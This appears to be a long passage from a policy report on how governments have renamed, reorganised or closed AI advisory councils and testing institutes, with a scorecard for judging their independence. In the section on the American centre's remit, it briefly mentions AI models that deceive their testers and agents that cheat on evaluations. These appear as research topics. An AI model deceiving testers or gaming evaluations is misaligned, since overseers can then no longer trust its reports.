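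Independent SAGE's influence on policy is hard to measure. It gave the public a detailed alternative to the government's account, but ministers did not adopt its goal of eliminating the virus. The government did not always follow the official SAGE either. In September 2020 SAGE put a short lockdown at the top of its list of options, but the government did not impose a national lockdown in England until November.

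### What to get in writing before joining

A candidate has most bargaining power just before accepting, when the government wants a respected name and has not yet announced it. The appointment letter could include terms like these:

1. Any member may attach a signed dissent to a report, and the body will publish the two together.
2. Members may speak publicly in their own names and answer legislators' questions without prior approval, provided they protect confidential papers.
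3. The department will supply the data that members request within 20 working days, or refuse in writing with reasons.
4. The minister may dismiss a member only for misconduct, incapacity or an undisclosed conflict of interest, and will publish the reasons.
5. If the government closes the body or stops convening it, members may keep its non-confidential papers and publish its unfinished work.
6. The government will pay a member's legal costs if someone sues over advice given in good faith, including after the member has left.

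Few candidates will get all six. The fourth is the hardest to win, and in some countries a minister may have no legal power to promise it. A minister gives up very little by agreeing to the fifth at the time of appointment, and it would make it much easier for members to continue outside the body. A later government may not consider itself bound by any of them, but a member can publish the letter and let others judge whether ministers kept to it. If a minister refuses even the first two, that helps the candidate decide whether to lend their name to the body.

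Before the first meeting, members should write down what would make them resign and give a copy to someone they trust. Otherwise they may keep finding reasons to stay, as dissenters inside Lyndon Johnson's administration did during the Vietnam War.

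## What has happened to government AI advisory bodies and institutes

Most people who have lost a seat on a government AI body had no chance to negotiate. Members of one American committee learned by email that their agency had ended it. In Australia, twelve nominees waited six months to hear that their body would never meet.

The government AI bodies that attract the most attention are testing institutes, not advisory councils. The institutes employ scientists to examine AI models, often before companies release them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. An institute's staff are officials who take instructions from a minister, while a council's members are outsiders who meet a few times a year to give opinions. The argument for political control is therefore stronger for an institute, since hardly anyone thinks officials should choose their own work and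 publish whatever they like.

A government can weaken an AI testing institute in the same ways as an advisory council, by replacing its head, cutting its budget, rewriting its remit or withholding its reports. Unlike most councils, an institute also depends on companies for access to what it studies. American and British companies let officials test unreleased models voluntarily, so an institute that annoys them may lose that access.

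### The American institute's three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. No statute created the institute, so the next administration could change almost anything about it without Congress's approval.

The AI Safety Institute's name changed first. In May 2025 officials planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic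 Researcher* (2026), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint did not fit the institute, which had never regulated anyone and could test a company's unreleased models only with the company's consent.

In *NIST Announcements*, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), told one of the agency's advisory committees that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would stay inside NIST and become industry's primary point of contact in government. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as the old core mission under a new name.

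That description held up well for about a year. The centre went on testing models, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to promoting the industry, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted. In May 2026 it announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests in classified facilities, and developers frequently hand over models with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the models themselves can do (NIST, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

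The centre's publications changed more than its testing did. In late 2024, before it was renamed, the centre and the British institute jointly published test results for two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the renaming, its best-known public evaluations have been of Chinese models. These are useful to companies considering those models, but they also suit a department that promotes American business, so they are weak evidence that the centre could publish unflattering findings about an American product.

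The centre was next renamed because of an order that had very little to do with it. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order kept the legal definition of the technology, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the sentence from Burkhardt's 2025 slides, with "AI" changed to "SI".

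Under the rest of that remit, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The first instruction could exclude more speculative dangers, such as models that deceive their testers, but it doesn't seem to have done so in practice, since the centre's research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The second is harder to reconcile with testing, because a body that argues abroad for lighter rules on American models has a reason not to find much wrong with them.

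NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that helps it develop AI guidelines. At the end of May 2026 it renamed the group from the AI Safety Consortium to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which seems to have reflected a real change of purpose. The National (2026) quotes NIST's explanation that the group now had wider goals, including innovation and adoption. The change was partial, since all six of the consortium's new task groups were to work on measuring and evaluating AI.

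### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. He was out after four days. According to Mitchell, a department official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk, that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

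Burns probably lost the job because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, his former employer. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. It is reasonable to worry about the head of a testing body judging a former employer's products, but Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. If the dispute was the reason, the removal was political, but it was not a punishment for his findings, since he had no time to make any.

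His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department said his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

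Nobody has shown that Fall left over a disagreement, and agencies often have acting heads. But an acting head who also runs the parent agency has limited time for one small centre, and less reason to defend it than a director with no other job. Australia's Climate Change Authority had a similar problem when a series of temporary chief executives ran it.

### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on the most capable AI models. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before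 releasing them to other partners.

The order doesn't name the testing centre or direct anyone to stop publishing. The relevant section mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the offices to consult, through the director of NIST.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* identifies Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre was to keep testing and share its results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

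The government had a serious security concern. Anthropic had recently built Mythos, a model so good at finding software weaknesses that the company at first released it only to selected organisations. A report on what such a model can do might show criminals which tool to use and roughly how. Even a list of the questions about biological weapons that a model answered well could be dangerous.

This concern justifies withholding test questions and detailed results. It is a weaker reason to withhold every conclusion, because the centre could report that a model's safeguards failed without describing how. The pause also affected the work that needed secrecy least, since the centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations and the June order gave the classified measurements to other agencies.

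#### Senator Budd's objection

The first prominent objection came from the president's party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd accepted the need to protect infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings helped other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped businesses avoid insecure models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

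Budd defended publication as a way for the United States to compete with China, rather than as a check on the government. This was probably the argument most likely to persuade the administration, but it gives no reason to publish a critical report on an American model.

Three weeks later the centre published the kind of report Budd had praised. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called a new Chinese model probably the most capable "open-weight" model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. It is unclear whether the letter had anything to do with the report.

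The GLM-5.2 report makes the security argument look selective. If describing weak safeguards is dangerous, it should be most dangerous for a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot take back the copies. There are some innocent explanations. The centre tests American models under confidential agreements but needs no permission to test a Chinese model that is already public, and American buyers benefit from a warning. Even so, the centre now publishes findings mainly about foreign products.

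The centre has continued to publish guidance. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a voluntary guide for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without being told to. The last of its ten recommended practices is to share information about such incidents publicly. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is roughly how much better people can do things with a model's help. Guidance of this kind covers how companies can test their products but does not include the results.

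Little is also public about the testing process that the June order set up. In August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. The White House had reportedly finished its voluntary framework by then but had not said what was in it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office still declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

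### Closer to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that the government had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relied on two unnamed former officials who knew about the discussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

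Others thought a closer relationship might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre had been easy to ignore and so had little influence to lose. In June, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

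The centre also needs money. Congress gives it $10 million a year. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. One bill before the House in June would have raised the amount to $20 million and written the centre's role into law. A more ambitious draft would have authorised $100 million.

The arrangement's informality is a bigger problem than its closeness to the White House. New Zealand's chief science adviser worked next to the prime minister, but everyone knew whom he answered to. If staff at the centre report to NIST on paper and to the White House in practice, an outsider who suspects that someone softened a finding will not know whom to ask. NIST's director also cannot easily defend the staff against instructions that may never have been written down. So far there is no public evidence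 that anyone has altered a result.

### Two closed American committees

In 2023 President Biden told the US Department of Homeland Security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on using AI safely in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The department announced the board's members in April 2024. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, along with academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out who should be responsible for what.

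The board ended in January 2025, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on Trump's first day in office. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and focus on national security. On the same day, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had created the board.

The dismissals covered advisory boards on every subject, so they were probably not aimed at this board's advice on AI. The board had not been especially independent either, since many of its members ran companies that stood to gain or lose from the government's AI policy. Those companies still have many other ways to reach the president, so the board's civil rights leaders and academics probably lost more.

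The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for the federal government, had a committee of about 20 unpaid experts on procurement policy. It began work on sustainability in 2022 and, around October 2024, started considering how agencies could use AI responsibly to become more efficient. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order* reports that the committee's members received an email on 25 February 2025 saying the agency's acting head had terminated it. The email cited Trump's order on closing unnecessary committees.

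Nicole Darnall, a professor at American University who sat on the committee, said the decision came without warning and surprised her, because the committee was working on efficiency, which the administration said it wanted. Another member suspected that the committee's recommendations would have interfered with plans to rewrite the government's purchasing rules. That is possible, but the committee had said little that anyone could object to, because its AI work had barely started.

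The Fulcrum describes the committee as statutory, which would have made the closure legally doubtful. It was more likely a discretionary committee that followed the rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which does not itself create most of the committees it covers. The agency's head acted alone in closing it, and the email mentioned no change in the law.

### Britain closes its councils and funds its institute

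Britain had two AI advisory bodies before it had a testing institute, and closed both within three months in 2023. The first was the AI Council, a non-statutory committee with members from universities and from companies including BT, Mastercard and DeepMind. According to the government's page, *AI Council*, it was meant to advise ministers, promote the adoption of AI and tackle negative perceptions of it. That remit made it unlikely to be a severe critic. It met for the last time on 21 June 2023, and the government invited its members to become individual advisers to the science and technology department.

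The second was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which dealt with less glamorous questions, such as how public bodies use algorithms. When the government founded the centre in 2018, staff assumed it would eventually get a statutory basis or move to arm's length, according to a former senior official quoted in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The centre outlasted three prime ministers and six of the secretaries of state responsible for it, and ministers gradually lost interest. In 2023 the department absorbed it completely. The board closed that September without an announcement, and the department edited the web page without alerting subscribers.

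The department said that the members had served fixed terms and that it wanted to draw on a wider group of experts. Both reasons are plausible, and the centre carried on. But a former member told Computer Weekly (*UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*) that the board could have continued. The member also said that the centre's staff had always taken the board's advice seriously, which suggests that the problem lay with people above them.

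Under the new arrangement, officials who wanted advice on a project would contact a suitable expert from a pool. This is convenient, and may well produce a better answer to a narrow technical question than a standing board would. But experts in the pool give advice only when an official asks, so nobody has the job of raising subjects the department has overlooked. The board had also kept minutes, and its members, unlike the experts in the pool, had come through the public appointments process.

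Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, sat on the AI Council and was the data ethics board's interim chair. He told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure but that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Ministers' attention had moved to the most advanced models. That summer the government was building a £100 million taskforce on them, with its own advisory board, ahead of an international summit on AI safety. One former member of the data ethics board thought politicians found distant dangers easier to discuss than the awkward details of how departments already used AI. That explanation is unfair to people who think the distant dangers are larger, though the money did go to work on those dangers.

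#### From safety to security

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it ran with the Home Office. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

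He was mostly right about its main research. The institute had studied weapons and cyber risks from the start, and it went on studying the dangers that AI researchers usually mean by "safety". In July 2025, for example, it launched a £15 million research programme on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The government did not punish it financially either. It received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year to spend, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026. By Transformer's count, that is almost six times the American centre's funding, and the institute has more than three times the staff.

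The new name marked a narrower remit on social harms. Bias had been a fairly small part of the institute's work, so the institute lost little. But the data ethics board, which had covered related questions about public services, had already closed. Together, the two changes left Britain with excellent official testing of dangerous capabilities but weaker official advice on questions such as whether a system for detecting welfare fraud treats people fairly. Regulators can still investigate such systems, and the data ethics centre's staff continued to work on them inside the department under another name.

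Like its American counterpart, the British institute is close to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. In Transformer's view, these connections have given the institute more influence across government. Such closeness is a worry in the American case, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the British institute's findings from reaching the public. Anthropic's published safety documents for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

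That is a good record, but the companies own those documents and choose what goes into them. The institute's staff work under strict confidentiality agreements and cannot compel a test. A British minister trying to silence the institute would have a harder time than Cairncross did, mainly because it is bigger and better known. Its legal protection is not much stronger, since it is part of a department.

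### Australia's body that never met

In 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, announced a permanent AI advisory body to follow a temporary expert panel that was helping him design mandatory "guardrails" for risky uses of AI. The money came from an A$21.6 million package in that year's budget. By February 2025 the Department of Industry had narrowed 275 applicants to 12 nominees, and Husic had asked them for their paperwork.

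They then heard nothing for six months, and Husic lost his post after the election in May. In August an official asked the office of the new minister, Tim Ayres, for permission to tell everyone that the body would not go ahead. An adviser agreed to tell the 12 nominees but not the other applicants. The department had spent 15 months and A$188,337 on the search.

These details are public because the Senate ordered the government to release the documents, and Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported on them. The documents include a script for officials to use if a nominee asked questions. Officials were to attribute the decision to "the rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and the delay to a rigorous selection process. In late 2025, the government announced that it would instead create an AI Safety Institute inside the department. A spokesperson called this a more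 dynamic approach, and the government said it did not want to rely "solely" on outside experts.

A change of policy explains the decision better than the script does. Over the same period, the government dropped the guardrails after the Productivity Commission advised it to pause work on them and to pass new AI laws only as a last resort. A body designed to advise on mandatory rules has less to do when the government no longer plans to introduce them. The same argument applied to part of the Climate Change Authority's work when Australia repealed its carbon price.

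An advisory body and an institute do different jobs, and the government could have had both. An institute's officials can test a model far more thoroughly than 12 part-time advisers could, but the advisers would have been freer to tell the minister that dropping the guardrails was a mistake. The public probably learned more about the reasons for the decision from the Senate's order than from anything the government volunteered.

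### Policy or retaliation?

| Body | Legal basis | What the government did | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | Executive action, inside NIST | Renamed it twice, removed a director, paused public evaluations | Innovation, then security | Still tests models, but publishes less about them and has no permanent head |
| US Homeland Security AI board | Executive order | Dismissed every member | Misuse of resources | Closed |
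| US GSA committee | Probably discretionary | Closed it by email | Reducing waste and bureaucracy | AI work ended within months |
| UK AI Council | Non-statutory | Stopped its meetings | None on its official page | Members invited to advise individually |
| UK data ethics board | Non-statutory | Ended it when terms expired | Wider and more flexible advice | Pool of experts |
| UK AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | Part of a department | Renamed it and narrowed its remit | Focus on security and crime | Large budget, no focus on bias |
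| Australian AI advisory body | Ministerial decision | Dropped it before making appointments | Fast-changing technology | Institute inside the department |

There is little evidence of retaliation in these cases. Hungary's Fiscal Council lost its funding weeks after it criticised a budget, but none of these seven bodies is known to have angered ministers with a particular report. The closest case is that of Burns, but the administration's quarrel was with his former employer.

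The British and Australian closures seem to have resulted from changes in policy. The British government had become much more interested in advanced models than in everyday algorithms, and the Australian government no longer favoured regulation. The two American committees were closed along with many others, and the second renaming of the American institute resulted from an order about vocabulary. The pause in publishing is the hardest to classify, because the security concern was real but officials were also competing for control of the work.

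Retaliation may also be rare here because these bodies seldom had the chance to provoke it. The Australian body never met, the GSA committee had held only preliminary meetings on AI, and the AI Council existed partly to improve AI's image. When a government closes a body before it reports, it never has to reject the body's advice, and nobody can know what that advice would have been.

Independence depends on whether someone can still give the same unwelcome advice in public, so it can be lost even without retaliation. The AI Council passes that test fairly easily, because its members were prominent people who could speak for themselves. The data ethics board does less well, because no standing group with the same access replaced it. The American pause on evaluations does worst, because companies lend the government versions of their models with weakened safeguards that outside researchers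 seldom get. Those researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but while the pause lasts nobody else can publish quite the same findings.

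## Setting up and judging an AI safety advisory council

An adviser has to ask the developer how an AI model behaves before release, or how often it has misbehaved inside the company, whereas outside scientists can buy a pesticide and test it on fish without the manufacturer's help. Because council members are part-time outsiders, they have an even weaker claim to the developer's evidence than government testers do.

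Suitable members are also scarce. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that industry pays for much of AI research. He argues that this money draws researchers towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. If a founder excludes everyone who has ever worked for an AI company, the council loses many of the people who understand the most capable models.

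Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish, such as how well a model can help with a cyberattack, but governments can keep much more than that secret. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of technology firms that it would not release its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that other firms would not volunteer for a process they knew little about, so the secrecy may have hurt the government's scheme.

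AI also changes faster than most expert bodies can write reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. At that pace, an AI council would mostly describe models no longer in use.

Finally, many of the governments that want advice on AI's dangers also want their own companies to win. Agriculture ministries have a similar conflict over pesticides, but they seldom argue that using more pesticide is safer. Some officials do argue something like this about AI. When Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, he said it would ensure that America kept leading the world (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said that "the risk of not being first is high" because adversaries would then pose more danger (Hindustan Times'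 *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). The argument is serious, but it puts advisers in a difficult position because anyone who recommends slowing down seems to be recommending a different risk.

### What carries over from other fields

Most of the older protections should help an AI council about as much as they help a climate council, because they limit what a minister can do to a body, and ministers have the same powers whatever the body's subject. These protections include a statute, staggered terms, limits on dismissal, a separate budget and the right to choose topics.

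An AI safety council needs stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the American vaccine committee, which let members with company ties serve and abstain from particular votes. That works when a vote concerns one company's vaccine. But a vote on safety rules for advanced models affects every large developer, so a member with shares in one of them would have to abstain from most of the council's important work. It makes more sense to exclude people with current ties, admit former employees after a waiting period, and invite company scientists as witnesses.

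A climate council's charter can require government departments to hand over their data. The same requirement would achieve much less for an AI council, because the companies have the data. An AI council therefore needs a way to get evidence from the companies, probably through a regulator or testing institute that already has some authority over them or goodwill with them. It also needs a faster publication process for urgent warnings. A 30-day delay is fine for a report on long-term policy, but it would make a warning about a model that goes on sale next week too late.

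### Measuring independence

Political scientists have tried to measure independence for decades, mostly in central banks and regulators. In 2002 Fabrizio Gilardi published an index for regulators, adapted from earlier work on central banks. It scores a regulator's founding law using questions on five subjects: the status of its head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer gets a value from 0 to 1. For example, the question on dismissing the head scores 1 if nobody can do so and 0 if the appointer can do so at will. Gilardi averages the answers within each subject and then averages the five subjects.

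Gilardi used the index mainly to explain why governments grant independence. He found that they grant more of it in fields such as utilities, where they need to convince investors that policy will not suddenly change. The evidence is mixed on whether formal independence leads to actual independence. Martino Maggetti found in 2007 that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice. In 2013 Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that it helped, as did the general strength of the rule of law. Both findings can be true if legal protection makes actual independence more likely without being essential or guaranteeing it.

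How often a central bank's governor changes is a cruder but more revealing measure of its independence. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries. In rich countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence predicted very little, but the turnover of governors predicted inflation fairly well. A rate above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, meaning that governors last four or five years at most, suggests that governors change when governments do. Argentina's governors lasted about a year on average between 1950 and 1989. Cukierman and Webb later counted how often a governor left within six months of a political transition, which is closer to what an advisory body should worry about.

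Low turnover among central bank governors can be a misleading sign of independence, since a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. High turnover can also be a result of high inflation rather than a cause, because governors sometimes lose their jobs over it.

The same idea is easy to adapt to a council. On a council of 12 with staggered six-year terms, about two people should leave each year, so seven departures in the six months after an election would need an explanation. But nobody seems to have validated either kind of measure on advisory bodies, and doing so would be hard because there is no statistic like the inflation rate for the quality of advice.

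### An illustrative scorecard

The scorecard below applies Gilardi's approach to advisory bodies. It is only an illustration, with arbitrary weights and some debatable scores. A body scores 0 on any item for which its founding text has no rule. Gilardi's index gives 0.33 to a law with no provision on dismissal, but the American cases suggest that governments usually treat such a gap as permission.

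| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | One leader or office can end the body | Ending it takes a wider decision, and a review is already due | Only a legislature can end it |
| Appointment | The government it advises picks freely | Open call, but that government picks | Open call, and someone else controls the shortlist |
| Removal | At will, or no rule | Stated grounds, which the convener judges | Stated grounds, which someone else judges |
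| Money | The government it advises decides what it gets | Fixed fees or several sources, but no guaranteed total | Its own budget for several years |
| Staff | The government it advises supplies them | Another organisation supplies them | It hires its own |
| Remit | Government chooses every question | The text lists subjects, but government steers the work | It can take up subjects unasked |
| Publication | Government decides | Public by default, with broad exceptions | It presents its own reports |
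| Duty to respond | None | Government must decide, but need not explain in public | Public answer with reasons, by a deadline |

The total score can be very misleading. A council that scored 0 on removal and 2 on everything else would get 14 out of 16, even though a minister could quickly replace all its members. One that scored 1 on everything might well last longer, despite a total of only 8.

A council with one very weak protection can be less likely to stay independent than one whose protections are all moderately strong. Suppose a hostile government tries all eight ways of controlling a council, and the council stays independent only if every protection holds. If seven protections each have a 95% chance of holding and the eighth has a 10% chance, the council's chance of staying independent is 0.95⁷ × 0.1, or about 7%. If all eight have an 80% chance, it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, even though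 the average protection is weaker. These figures are invented, and real attempts would not be independent of one another. A real government would also make the problem worse by attacking the weakest protection first.

Some zeros matter more than others. A government that picks a council's members or decides what they may publish can control the council through that power alone, whereas having no duty to respond only lets it ignore the council. It is therefore better to look at the zeros first and ask who could exploit each one on its own.

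### Four councils and their founding texts

| Item | UN panel | EU panel | Canada's council | US president's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Appointment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Publication | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Duty to respond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 16 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

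#### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Under its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 members serve three-year terms and are to produce a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, plus shorter briefs when they consider them necessary. The secretary-general proposes the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The panel may not cover military AI, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

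The panel's main attraction is that no single government controls it. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, but the panel's founding resolution includes no such step for its report, which should make the panel quicker and blunter. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide the panel and that richer countries firmly opposed it. The developing countries had a point, because a government that helped shape a report finds it harder to dismiss. Nobody has to respond to this panel, so its influence depends on whether governments want to listen.

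The United States has already objected to the UN's 40-member AI panel. According to Inquirer, an American official said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel. The UN had picked the members from more than 2,600 candidates after three of its bodies reviewed the applications. The complaint about transparency has some basis, because an open call shows who could apply but doesn't explain why particular people were chosen.

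The conflict rules are fairly demanding on paper. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests and keep the disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share an affiliation, but the rule doesn't cap how many can come from the industry as a whole. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

The panel's funding and timetable are weaker points. The UN Secretariat has to support the panel "within existing resources", and the resolution invites donations from states, foundations and companies. Donors' names will be public, but an AI developer could still help pay for a panel that assesses its products. All 40 terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, so the Assembly will choose a whole new panel at once. Before that, in the session that starts in September 2027, it may reconsider whether the panel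 should continue.

The resolution also doesn't say who sets the panel's rules of procedure. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on much more. The omission gives members useful freedom for now, but a later dispute over procedure could turn into one over who controls the panel.

#### The European Union panel

The EU's scientific panel has the same total but almost the opposite weaknesses. The AI Act requires the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the European Commission cannot abolish it without new legislation. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models.

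The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, and at most three members may come from any one member state.

The panel's best feature is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a risk from a general-purpose model. It works as follows:

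1. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from anyone.
2. A majority of the panel, 31 of 60, must vote to issue it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, for example by demanding information from the company or evaluating the model.
4. If the Office decides against acting, it closes the alert.

This gives an advisory body a direct link to someone with legal power, which few bodies in other fields have had. Requiring a majority is reasonable, since an alert could seriously damage a company. The Office may take longer than two weeks to respond, because the period starts only when the alert is complete and the Office can ask for more information. The regulation also doesn't require the Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert.

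The panel can also seek evidence from companies, but only under strict conditions. A third of the members must authorise the request, and the lead expert must show that the task cannot be done without the information. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves, only the lead expert and the task's contributors may see the documents. These limits protect trade secrets, and a company would probably fight a looser rule. They also mean that most members would have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence for it.

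The Office's influence over the panel is the main worry. The Office and the Commission's research service jointly supply the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Members receive fees for tasks that the Office requests, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The Commission can dismiss members only on stated grounds, but it decides whether to renew their two-year terms, so it could wait until 2028 to drop a troublesome member. This matters little while the Office wants to enforce the law, but if the Commission came under pressure to go easy on AI companies, the panel would have trouble resisting with staff supplied by the Office and the research service.

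#### Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, launched the National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026 with 13 members. Its founding text is a press release. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises independent advice and says that a small team in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department, will support the council. It seems to set no terms of office, grounds for dismissal or duty to publish. A spokesperson said Carney will "play an active role" in setting the agenda (Karadeglija, 2026, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*).

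The council is responsible for safety, but also for speeding up the use of AI and building up "national champions". A member who thinks a Canadian company's model is dangerous would have to say so in a group that is also meant to help that company grow.

Several members have investments in the industry or close ties to the government. They include Jordan Jacobs, who co-founded an AI investment firm, and Thomas Pitfield, who was Carney's principal secretary before Carney appointed him to the Senate this summer. Pitfield also ran digital campaigns for the governing Liberals, according to Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council*. Patrick Pichette, an ex officio member, runs the government's new digital agency.

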